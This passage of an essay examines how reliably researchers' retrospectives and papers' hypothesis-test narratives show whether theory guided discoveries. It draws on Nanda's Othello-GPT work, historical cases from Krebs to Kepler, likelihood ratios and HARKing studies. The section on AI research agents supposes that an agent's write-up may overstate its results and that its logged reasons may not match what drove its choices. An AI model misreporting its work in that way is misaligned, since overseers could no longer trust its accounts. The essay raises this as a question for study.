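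But the calculation accounts only for chance. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn that some saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, look richly structured mainly because the original image is. The random transformers raise the same problem for sparse autoencoders, and a detailed pattern does not rule it out.

Even when a pattern is real and detailed, as with the bracket head, the description of it still needs testing on new examples. The attention patterns of the name mover heads are far too regular to be noise, yet the three-step account of the circuit fails on some names and prompts.

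Olah and Jermyn's argument also can't establish how common a pattern is. One clear feature for Arabic proves that such features exist, even if somebody searched through thousands of features to find it. To know whether most features are like it, readers need the results of the rest of the search.

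## How far can researchers' own retrospectives be trusted?

Outsiders know about Sharkey's badly scaled penalty and the misleading averages in the GPT-2 work only because the researchers described them afterwards. Retrospectives like these often correct the impression a paper gives. But a retrospective is also a narrative, and its author has to decide where to start and what to leave out.

Nanda's account of his work on Othello-GPT is about as good as retrospectives get. He wrote it soon after the 20 hours of research, mostly by turning his notes into prose. He copied one note word for word (it begins "Omg idea!") and told readers where to find the code he had written as he went. He still calls it a "somewhat stylised" narrative, and he can't recall exactly how he came up with the most interesting step, reversing the colours on alternate moves. He thinks he had noticed that the neuron fired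 on every other move within a game, though not for the same player in every game. He had also seen that some boards had black on D1 and white on E2, while others had the reverse. Either observation could have given him the idea.

The post also gives two sizes for what seems to be the same batch of games. In his general advice at the top, Nanda says he looked for neurons' strongest responses in 100 games, but in the story of the research he says 50, even though he had his notes at hand when he wrote both. The difference doesn't matter, and his code would probably show which figure is right.

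### How an account drifts

Forgetting probably explains both problems. Researchers are especially likely to forget what they had no reason to write down, and an idea that comes to someone scrolling through plots goes unrecorded unless they stop to make a note.

Hindsight is harder to notice because it adds things to the account. Nanda calls the heads that attended to alternate moves his first hint, but says he didn't notice it at the time. He recognized it as a hint only once he knew the answer, so it can't have guided him. Someone retelling the story briefly would probably mention the hint and leave out that he had missed it.

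Nanda was also writing to teach. Before telling the story, he lists lessons, such as being decisive and preferring to understand one small thing in depth, and he illustrates most of them with an example from the project. An account like this is more likely to include events that illustrate a lesson than events that don't. He does warn readers against generalising from one example and says that he was probably lucky.

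Ordinary habits of speech can distort an account, as can a wish for credit. Nanda told The Inside View that "we found" induction heads by looking at a two-layer model, although he had told Filan that he joined Anthropic after the discovery. People often say "we" about a team, but a listener would assume he had been there. He also said that the heads occur in models with up to 70 billion parameters. When the interviewer asked about this, he explained that the paper had stopped at 13 billion and that he had checked a larger model himself, partly to have a bigger number for his talks. Without the question, listeners would have attributed his later work to the paper.

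The appeal of a good story can also distort retrospectives. People remember details such as Nanda training his linear probe without further checks partly because he was late for work. The story of how grokking was found now includes a holiday that may belong to a different project. In *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, Lynch and Coulter discuss the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's argument that luck and eureka moments become settled parts of a discovery only after other scientists have recognised it. A similar flash of insight about an idea that fails does not become part of a discovery story.

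### Krebs and the expensive amino acid

The historian Frederic Holmes compared scientists' publications and recollections with what they had written in the laboratory. In his 1995 talk *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, he describes a case in which the main question is whether an idea guided a discovery.

In 1932 the biochemist Hans Krebs published the chemical cycle by which the liver makes urea. His crucial clue was that the liver makes urea from ammonia much faster when ornithine, an amino acid, is present. Krebs wrote in 1973 that he had come across this while measuring the rate under many different conditions. Five years later he recovered the notebook from his research assistant's widow and went through it with the historian Frederic Holmes. Krebs again said that he and his assistant had tested all sorts of substances "without any too specific ideas".

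The notebook didn't quite match this account. Krebs had concentrated on a few substances, particularly the most common amino acids, and varied the conditions. He then suddenly tried ornithine, during a run of experiments that seemed to be moving away from amino acids. Holmes checked the 1932 catalogue of the supplier named in the notebook and found that ornithine was one of its most expensive amino acids. Krebs had a very tight budget and had not yet tried many of the cheaper ones.

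Holmes therefore suspected that Krebs had a reason for choosing ornithine. Urea contains two nitrogen atoms, and Krebs had told him that he once briefly wondered whether one came from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has an extra nitrogen atom, so it would have been natural to try. Krebs read this interpretation, thought about it "again and again", and stuck to his own version. In his book on Krebs, Holmes left the question open, since Krebs might have tried ornithine simply because somebody had a small sample to hand.

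Even a complete list of the experiments, in order, could not show why Krebs tried ornithine. Holmes suggested that a surprising result can overshadow the short-lived hypothesis that led to the experiment. If he was right about Krebs, the hypothesis guided the discovery and Krebs sincerely forgot it, which goes against the assumption that scientists exaggerate the role of theory when they look back.

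Krebs remembered few details, but vivid memories can mislead too. In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl tested how DNA copies itself. They grew bacteria in heavy nitrogen, switched them to ordinary nitrogen, and spun the DNA in a centrifuge, which separated it into bands by density. If each new molecule keeps one strand of an old one, a band should appear halfway between heavy and light. In 1965 Meselson and Stahl wrote that their second and third experiments had worked beautifully, "so we renumbered them 1 and 2".

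Holmes asked Meselson in 1987 about the real first experiment. Meselson said he had mixed up the tubes, but when he developed the film and saw three sharp bands, particularly the middle one, he knew the question was settled. He ran yelling across the street to a party.

When Meselson recovered the films in 1992, Holmes could find none from that experiment that showed three bands. However, the margin of the centrifuge log had a sketch of three bands, apparently in Meselson's hand. Holmes proposed that Meselson had drawn what he expected, had seen only two bands, and had later swapped the expectation and the result in his memory. But without the middle band, the film would not have settled anything. Meselson rejected the explanation, and the two then spent more than three hours with all the documents without finding an explanation that fitted everything. They did agree that the films contained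 the first signs that the experiment would work.

Allan Franklin describes another case from Holmes's last book in his review for American Scientist (2005). Seymour Benzer, who mapped the genes of a virus, recalled 11 years later that the significance of one result had been obvious to him "at once". When he and Holmes checked his laboratory records, they found that the events leading to this insight had taken 15 months.

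Holmes found that much of what scientists told him was remarkably accurate when he checked it, so he did not dismiss memories as worthless. But he became less confident in them after a colleague interviewed him about his own career. He had a stock of stories ready but could hardly fill the gaps between them, and he couldn't remember any events from one whole year of graduate school. When the colleague suggested a plausible reason for his choice of an early research subject, he didn't know whether to accept it.

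### Little green men

When several people took part in a discovery, historians can also compare their memories. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal on the charts from a radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed. Its pulses, about 1.3 seconds apart, came from the first known pulsar, a kind of rotating star.

The archive record *Steve Woolgar research materials on pulsars* lists interviews with 39 scientists that Woolgar, a sociologist, collected between 1973 and 1976. In a 1976 article he compared accounts of the discovery of pulsars, and the participants' recollections of the sequence of events did not fully agree. Documents did little to resolve the differences, because Woolgar found that notes and logbooks "either contained little information or have been lost".

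*The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) returns to a disagreement over whether the group seriously considered that the pulses came from an alien civilisation. In a 2008 recording, Hewish said he'd had to take the idea seriously. He also recalled that Martin Ryle, who led the observatory, had half-jokingly proposed burning the records in case somebody tried to reply. Bell Burnell (Bell's later name) told Penny in 2011 that the idea of "little green men" had always been a joke. She had no memory of Ryle discussing secrecy and thought people had only recently started to mention it.

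Older documents mostly support Hewish. Bell wrote in her 1968 thesis that the possibility of an intelligent source "was not ruled out". In a letter that February, Ryle listed intelligent beings as one of two plausible explanations, then said that this one could perhaps be discounted. He made the remark about burning the records in a 1971 talk, so it was not a recent addition. Penny concludes that Hewish and Ryle took the idea seriously for about three weeks, and that the accounts differ because members of the group did not tell one another everything. The Nature paper never mentions aliens, although it rules out a source with an orbit like the earth's.

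The participants also differ on whether the idea of aliens guided the research. Hewish described his timing measurements as a test for little green men, since the orbit of a planet carrying a transmitter would affect the timing of the pulses. His co-author John Pilkington said that aliens were always a possibility but "didn't really drive the investigation". Both could be right, because anyone who found such regular pulses would probably have wanted to time them.

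The American Institute of Physics warns readers of its interviews, including one with the astronomer Michael Disney (1976), that memories can change with later experiences, contact with other people and feelings about the event. Bell Burnell had lived for more than forty years with headlines such as "The Girl who Spotted the Little Green Men", which might incline anyone to play down the idea of little green men.

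### The same work in a paper and an interview

In *Contexts of scientific discourse* (1984), the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay compared papers by two biochemists with interviews the scientists gave about the work. One of them, Leman, studied how cells make ATP, a molecule that supplies them with energy. His paper says that recent results from several laboratories suggest a new model, and proposes "a critical test". In the interview, he said that the head of his former laboratory had pulled him out of a seminar and explained the idea in about 30 seconds. Leman felt that it must be right, and they sat down to design experiments "to prove, test this". Those experiments produced the results that the paper cites as suggesting the model. The "several laboratories" seem to have been two, and Leman had worked in one of them.

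Leman's paper puts the data first, while his interview puts the idea first, the kind of rearrangement Medawar complained about. Gilbert and Mulkay argue that scientists have two ways of describing their work, and they don't treat the interview as the true account. Scientists write papers as if the conclusions followed impersonally from the data, but in conversation they also talk about hunches, friendships and habits. The other biochemist, Spender, explained that his group used mannitol because somebody in Japan had used it ten years earlier and they saw no reason to change.

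An interviewer's questions also affect the answers. Leman conceded that his model included little about the physical mechanism, but only after the interviewers told him that other biochemists often criticised it for this.

Gilbert and Mulkay acknowledge that two papers and two interviews are a small sample. In other work they recommended studying only how scientists talk, not what they did. That seems an overreaction, because if Leman's idea came before the experiments, dated laboratory records could confirm it, whatever he emphasised in the interview.

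### Kepler's false starts

Readers tend to trust authors who admit their failures, but such accounts can still be inaccurate. In *Astronomia nova* (1609), his book showing that Mars moves in an ellipse, Johannes Kepler described the failed attempts that came first, whereas earlier astronomers had usually just derived their theories. According to Voelkel's *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* (2001), historians have found that Kepler's story is not a true history of his research, and Kepler never claimed that it was.

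In the book, Kepler tries the most general model of the traditional kind, finds that it fails, and only then turns to the physical cause of the planets' motion. He had actually been looking for a physical cause since he began working with Tycho Brahe, and he finished his research on the traditional model only after he had done some of the work that the book presents later.

Voelkel thinks that Kepler chose this order because he knew astronomers would object to using physics in planetary theory, which they regarded as a branch of mathematics. Tycho had objected "vehemently" to Kepler's approach, and after Tycho's death his son-in-law gained the right to censor any of Kepler's work that used Tycho's observations. If the traditional method failed first, the turn to physics would look unavoidable. When Kepler's friend David Fabricius devised a traditional model whose ellipse seemed almost identical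 to Kepler's, Kepler attacked it viciously and broke off their correspondence.

Kepler's failures may have been real, but he chose which ones to report and in what order, so they could still have served his argument. His candour about them is therefore weak evidence that the research went as he described.

### Which accounts deserve more trust?

Some retrospectives are still much more trustworthy than others. Readers can reasonably prefer accounts that were given soon after the events, include details outsiders can check, have support from independent witnesses, and go against the speaker's own interests.

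Applying these tests takes some judgement. Penny builds his history around the recording Hewish made some forty years later, because it agrees with the documents from 1968. Meselson remembered many details, but the one that mattered most to him does not match the films. Colleagues who have told one another a story for years can no longer independently confirm it.

Admitting a mistake can also hurt researchers less than it seems to. Anthropic wrote that its researchers had set out to show that their model did not plan its rhymes, which made their finding that it did more impressive. The researchers who studied GPT-2 gained much less by admitting that their first averages had hidden two kinds of attention head.

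The same tests can be applied to two of Nanda's accounts of the Othello project:

| Test | Blog post on the process | Interview with The Inside View |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Soon after the work, from notes | Later that year, in conversation |
| Detail | Names the moves, layers and neurons he tried | Goes from the failed probes to the answer |
| Independent support | Code from the time, but no other witness | None for the order of events |
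| Cost to Nanda | Admits guesses, shortcuts and a forgotten step | Little |

The blog post is the better source for how Nanda reached the idea, so it makes sense to believe that the patching experiment and the neuron came before the answer. But he wrote both accounts. His code might show which experiments he ran, but nobody else can confirm what he was thinking when he saw the flipped board. The best evidence for that is the note that begins "Omg idea!", because he wrote it before he trained the probe.

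The interview is more useful as evidence of his general outlook. He said that his research style owed a lot to a "deep seated conviction that models are comprehensible". Such a broad belief could well have made him suspicious of the original Othello result, but it would not have led him to look for "mine" and "theirs".

### When software logs every step

Historians may not need memories as much when the researcher is an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and runs experiments. The software can save every command, every result and everything the model writes.

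The agent's own write-up may still overstate its results, even though an agent has no career to advance. The agent learned to write partly from papers by people who did have careers to advance, and its training may also have rewarded reports that sound successful.

Repeating a measurement is enough to expose an overstated result, but checking an account of how the result was reached requires comparing the write-up with the log. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for interpretability research by agents, though it would not be hard to do. If an agent's paper on the bracket head began with "We hypothesised", a reader could search the log for the first mention of the hypothesis and see whether it came before the patching sweep. A few hundred such comparisons would show how often hypothesis-test narratives are true, at least when agents write them.

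Even a complete log would omit what the model learned in training, because it begins when the agent receives its task. If the training data already described the idea the agent is supposed to discover, readers might not be able to tell from the log whether the agent worked it out during the project or remembered it.

The reasons an AI agent writes in its research log may not match the computation that led to its choices. The agent might give a sensible reason for patching a particular attention head even though a stray word in its instructions caused the choice. Checking this would require interpretability research on the agent.

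The log may also omit what people did before and after the run, such as choosing the question, writing the instructions and deciding which runs to keep. If they ran the agent fifty times and published one log, that log could be accurate and still badly mislead readers about how easily the agent finds such results. Few people will read a million lines, so somebody has to write a summary, which is another narrative that needs checking.

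AI agents make one new kind of evidence possible. Researchers can't rerun the Othello project to see whether Nanda would have made the discovery without the linear representation hypothesis, but they can run the same agent many times, with and without the theory in its instructions, and count how often it makes the discovery. The theory would probably still be in the model's training data, so a clean test might require training another model without it.

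## How much does a paper's own story tell us about the role of theory?

Most interpretability papers come without a complete log, public notebook, interview or candid blog post, so the published narrative is often the only evidence of how a result arose. Readers have to decide how much weight to give it.

A paper's own story deserves some weight. "We hypothesised that an attention head does this" is some evidence that the team had the idea first, but how much depends on how often authors write such a sentence when it isn't true.

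### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly a paper's narrative supports the claim that theory guided the work. For now, "theory guided the work" means that a theory led the researchers to predict the result and look for it. The ratio is the probability that a paper would have a given narrative if theory guided the work, divided by the probability that it would have the same narrative if theory did not. If the ratio is 1, the narrative is not evidence either way.

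The numbers in this example are invented. Before opening a paper, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that theory guided the work. Suppose that 80% of papers from guided projects have a hypothesis-test narrative, but so do 50% of papers from other projects, because that is how people learn to write papers. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. To use it, the reader multiplies the odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

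odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.3/0.7) × 1.6 ≈ 0.69

Odds of 0.69 are a probability of about 41% (0.69/1.69). That is a modest change, given that the researchers said explicitly that their hypothesis came first.

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 projects, theory guides 300, and 240 of those lead to papers with a hypothesis-test narrative. Another 350 such papers come from the other 700 projects, so theory guided 240 of the 590 papers with that narrative, or 41%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for the chance that someone who tests positive has a disease. The table adds two other features a reader might find in a paper, also with invented rates.

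| What the paper contains | Rate if theory guided the work | Rate if it did not | Papers from the 300 guided projects | Papers from the other 700 | Chance that theory guided the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis-test narrative | 0.8 | 0.5 | 240 | 350 | 41% |
| A dated prediction that came true | 0.2 | 0.01 | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| An admission that nobody foresaw the result | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6 | 210 | 3% |

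Few papers contain a dated prediction, even when theory guided the work. When a paper does contain one, it is strong evidence that theory played a role, because a team working without a theory could rarely produce one. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers publicly register a time-stamped plan before they collect or see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper if the plan is detailed enough.

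The 1% in the table assumes that the prediction was specific and that the team didn't make fifty others. If a team records many loose predictions and publishes the successful ones, the rate without guidance might be 10%, and the reader's estimate should rise from 30% to only 46%. Turner's team left most of its predictions unpublished, so outsiders can't count the misses.

Under the same invented rates, a paper without a hypothesis-test narrative is more informative than a paper with one, because most authors follow the convention of including it. The narrative is missing from the papers of 20% of theory-guided projects and 50% of the others, so a reader who sees a paper without it should lower the probability that theory guided the project from 30% to 15%.

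### When researchers admit surprise

The drop to 3% depends on the narrow meaning of guidance, in which a theory predicts the result. Researchers are very unlikely to say they didn't foresee a result that their theory predicted. But a theory can also lead researchers to a question, provide their tools, or make an old result look wrong, and in those cases what they find can still surprise them.

Suppose guidance includes all of those roles, and that 25% of guided projects lead to a paper that reports surprise, compared with 30% of the others. The same admission now lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a project was guided, from 30% to only 26%. In the chess and Othello projects, neither Jenner nor Nanda foresaw the details of what he found, but each began with an expectation that gave him a reason to look.

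Authors may also exaggerate their surprise, because an unexpected result makes a better story. Anthropic may have done this when it announced that its model plans its rhymes. If authors have this incentive, their reports of surprise are weaker evidence than the table suggests, even about whether they predicted the result.

### Correcting a count

Counting the papers that have a hypothesis-test narrative is an unreliable way to measure how often theory guides discoveries in interpretability. If 60 of 100 surveyed papers have one, theory may have guided more or less than 60% of the work, because some of the 60 come from projects that theory did not guide and some guided projects are among the other 40.

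Let *g* be the true share of guided projects. Let *s* be the share of guided projects whose papers have a hypothesis-test narrative, *u* the share of unguided projects whose papers have one, and *r* the share the survey finds. The papers it counts come from both groups:

r = s × g + u × (1 − g)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives r = u + g × (s − u). Subtracting u and dividing by s − u then gives

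g = (r − u)/(s − u)

With s at 80% and u at 50%, the true share is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or about 33%. As a check, 33 guided projects would produce about 27 papers with the narrative and 67 unguided ones would produce about 33, which makes 60. The answer changes a great deal with u:

| Unguided projects whose papers have the narrative | True share of guided projects |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
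| 55% | 20% |

All three rows are consistent with the same 60 papers, so someone who classified every paper correctly still couldn't tell which row is right.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain when it fails. If s and u are equal, the test can't distinguish the two groups, and the formula divides by zero. Some rates also produce impossible results for a given count. If u were 65%, the formula would put the share of guided projects at −33%, so at least one of the assumed rates would have to be wrong. The rates must also hold for the group under study, so nobody can simply borrow them from another field.

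Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the separate study that checked the test's accuracy. It included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

Interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. Estimating u requires a set of discoveries known to have been made without guidance from theory. Suppose a researcher found ten, and five of the papers had a hypothesis-test narrative. The 95% confidence interval for u would run from about 19% to 81%. If u were 19%, the survey of 100 papers would imply that theory guided 67% of the work. If u were 60%, it would imply that theory guided none.

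Surveying more papers reduces only the sampling error. If both rates were known exactly, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points with 100 papers and less than 2 with 10,000. But more papers would not help us choose between 20%, 33% and 50%.

### From dissertation to journal article

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for interpretability. Researchers in other fields have measured something related by comparing an early written version of a project with the published one.

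Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues compared 142 doctoral dissertations in management and applied psychology with the journal articles that came from them. Retraction Watch's *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014) quotes their finding that 889 of the 1,978 hypotheses in the dissertations (44.9%) were statistically significant, compared with 645 of 978 (65.9%) in the articles. Authors had dropped hypotheses that failed, added ones that succeeded, reversed the direction of some predictions, and altered data.

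The comparison depends on the dissertation being the more candid version. George Banks, a co-author, told Longwood University for *Researchers sometimes manipulate data* that he thinks it is, because doctoral students are under less pressure to support a hypothesis and have more oversight. A Retraction Watch reader called the design a crude form of preregistration.

Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices Among Researchers in the Most Research-Productive Management Programs*, repeated the comparison with 63 dissertations by people who later took jobs in ten leading American management programmes. They found nearly the same pattern, with the ratio rising from 0.58 to 1.47. Of the 970 hypotheses in the published articles, 619 (63.8%) did not appear in the dissertations, and none of the articles presented these as later additions.

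Most of the improvement seems to have come from authors choosing which hypotheses to publish. They carried over 28.3% of the supported hypotheses in their dissertations but only 10.4% of the unsupported ones. Among the 351 hypotheses that Kepes and colleagues could match between a dissertation and an article, 22 went from unsupported to supported and 21 went the other way, so the total hardly changed.

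It is harder to say how many of the 619 new hypotheses the authors wrote to fit results they already had. Kepes and colleagues rightly call them only "potentially HARKed". If authors had written all of them after seeing the results, nearly all should have succeeded, but about 42% failed. Some may have been real tests of new ideas, and editors or reviewers may have asked for others.

### Why the rates may not transfer

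We can't get a value for u from the dissertation studies, because they measure whether a hypothesis changed between the dissertation and the article, not whether theory guided the work. If a student's first theory fails and the student then tests a better one, the student has used theory both times, but the article will mention only the second. The dissertation is also a finished account, so the student may already have tidied it.

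The sample is also selective. Kepes and colleagues began with 86 dissertations that tested a hypothesis, but could use only the 63 that had led to an article that also tested one. All of this was early-career work, in a field where a paper typically lists explicit hypotheses and reports whether each passed a statistical test. An interpretability paper may instead have one loosely worded hypothesis and a dozen plots.

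Rates differ even between neighbouring fields. In *Gray (Literature) Matters*, Cairo, Green and colleagues (2020) compared dissertations with publications in social psychology. They also found that unsupported hypotheses tended to disappear, but that authors had altered or added few hypotheses afterwards. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies omitted a registered hypothesis and more than half added one, but there was not enough evidence that the added hypotheses were more often significant. Readers of a preregistered study should therefore check the registration.

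Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024) found a way to study the problem from papers alone. In *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, they collected 206 studies of mice given diazepam, a drug that can relieve anxiety or cause sedation. Researchers interpret more movement as a sign of less anxiety and less movement as a sign of sedation. The mice can't have known which result the researchers expected, so predictions and results should have been unrelated.

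The drug's stated purpose and the direction of the result were closely related. When activity rose and the authors had stated what the drug was for, they called it an anti-anxiety drug in 42 of 46 cases. When activity fell, they called it a sedative in 35 of 42. None of the 206 papers reported that the drug's effect on these measures had gone against the authors' expectations. Rosso and colleagues estimate that, of the researchers who stated a prediction, 80% in one test and 64% in the other chose it after seeing the results. If 30% of researchers also leave unexpected results unpublished, the estimates fall to 72% and 51%.

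These rates are probably unusually high. Diazepam has both effects, and it was usually included only as a check on the experiment, so authors may not have thought much about how they described it. The method could still work elsewhere. If several teams ran similar tests of whether language models plan their rhymes and got different answers, someone could check whether each team's introduction predicted its result.

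### Shared conventions

Likelihood ratios multiply only when pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a paper, a blog post and a talk all present a discovery as a hypothesis test, and each has a ratio of 1.6. If the three were independent, they would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 64%. If the author wrote the post and the talk from the paper's introduction, those two add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at the 41% that the paper alone supports.

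Papers by different people can also share a source in what their authors have learned a paper should look like. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that psychologists wrote up exploratory findings as tests because editors and reviewers came to value hypothesis-driven research above exploratory work. *Position* (2024) argues that most empirical research in machine learning is exploratory but "fashioned as confirmatory". It mainly criticizes papers that introduce a new method, and it argues this without counting papers, so it doesn't provide the missing rate either.

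Authors can follow the convention without lying. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* distinguishes inventing a prediction from merely making an introduction more beautiful once the results are in. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* calls the narrative the essence of an ideal paper, and an author can follow that advice without saying anything about the order of events.

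Some instructions for AI agents now include the same convention. Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing*, a guide for an AI agent, describes a paper as "a story, not a collection of experiments" and tells the agent never to run experiments that don't connect to the story. Because they would share this guide, a thousand papers by such agents would be closer to one piece of evidence about how discoveries happen than to a thousand. But the guide also tells the agent to save every batch of experiments with a description, so a record of the research should still exist outside the paper.

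### What a paper can still reveal

Some parts of a paper follow the convention much less than the introduction does. Authors have to be accurate in a contribution statement because their colleagues will read it. The contribution statements in the chess and Othello papers reveal more about the order of events than the introductions do.

The method can be informative too. The fractal experiment by Shai and colleagues has a very high likelihood ratio because it depended on the theory. A sweep over every attention head has a ratio much closer to 1.

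A citation shows only that the authors knew of a theory by the time they finished the paper. They may have used it from the start or found it while writing the related work section.

A reported surprise is stronger evidence in a field where researchers rarely report them. Nobody admitted to being surprised in the mouse studies, so a single admission would have stood out. Interpretability researchers report surprises fairly freely, as Olah and colleagues did in *Zoom In*, so readers should give each one less weight.

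### A few unusually open authors

The discoveries with good records are not a random sample, so they are a poor basis for estimating the missing rates. One researcher, Nanda, worked on the induction heads papers, modular addition, Othello-GPT and Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, and *How I Think About My Research Process* is the first of four posts he wrote on doing and writing up research. Most of the other detailed accounts come from Anthropic's researchers and from a few people who post on the same forums.

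Researchers' openness may also be related to how they work. Someone who likes exploring may be happier to describe a project full of accidents than someone who thinks good research starts from a theory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that theory guides half of all discoveries, and that researchers write a candid account of 5% of those and 15% of the rest. Theory would then have guided only 25% of the discoveries that have candid accounts. The bias could also run the other way. Turner wanted to test shard theory, which gave his team a reason to record predictions that a less theoretical team would not have made.

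Nearly all of these projects succeeded, too. To judge whether theory is a good guide, we need to know how often people followed a theory and found nothing, and those people had little to publish. The well-documented cases can show that published narratives sometimes leave out how a discovery happened, and in what ways, but not how often.

A fairer sample would start with interpretability papers chosen at random, whether or not their authors had kept notes. The researchers collecting the sample would then have to ask every team for dated material and report how many refused or had none. Even twenty or thirty cases would help, because we currently have no defensible value for u.
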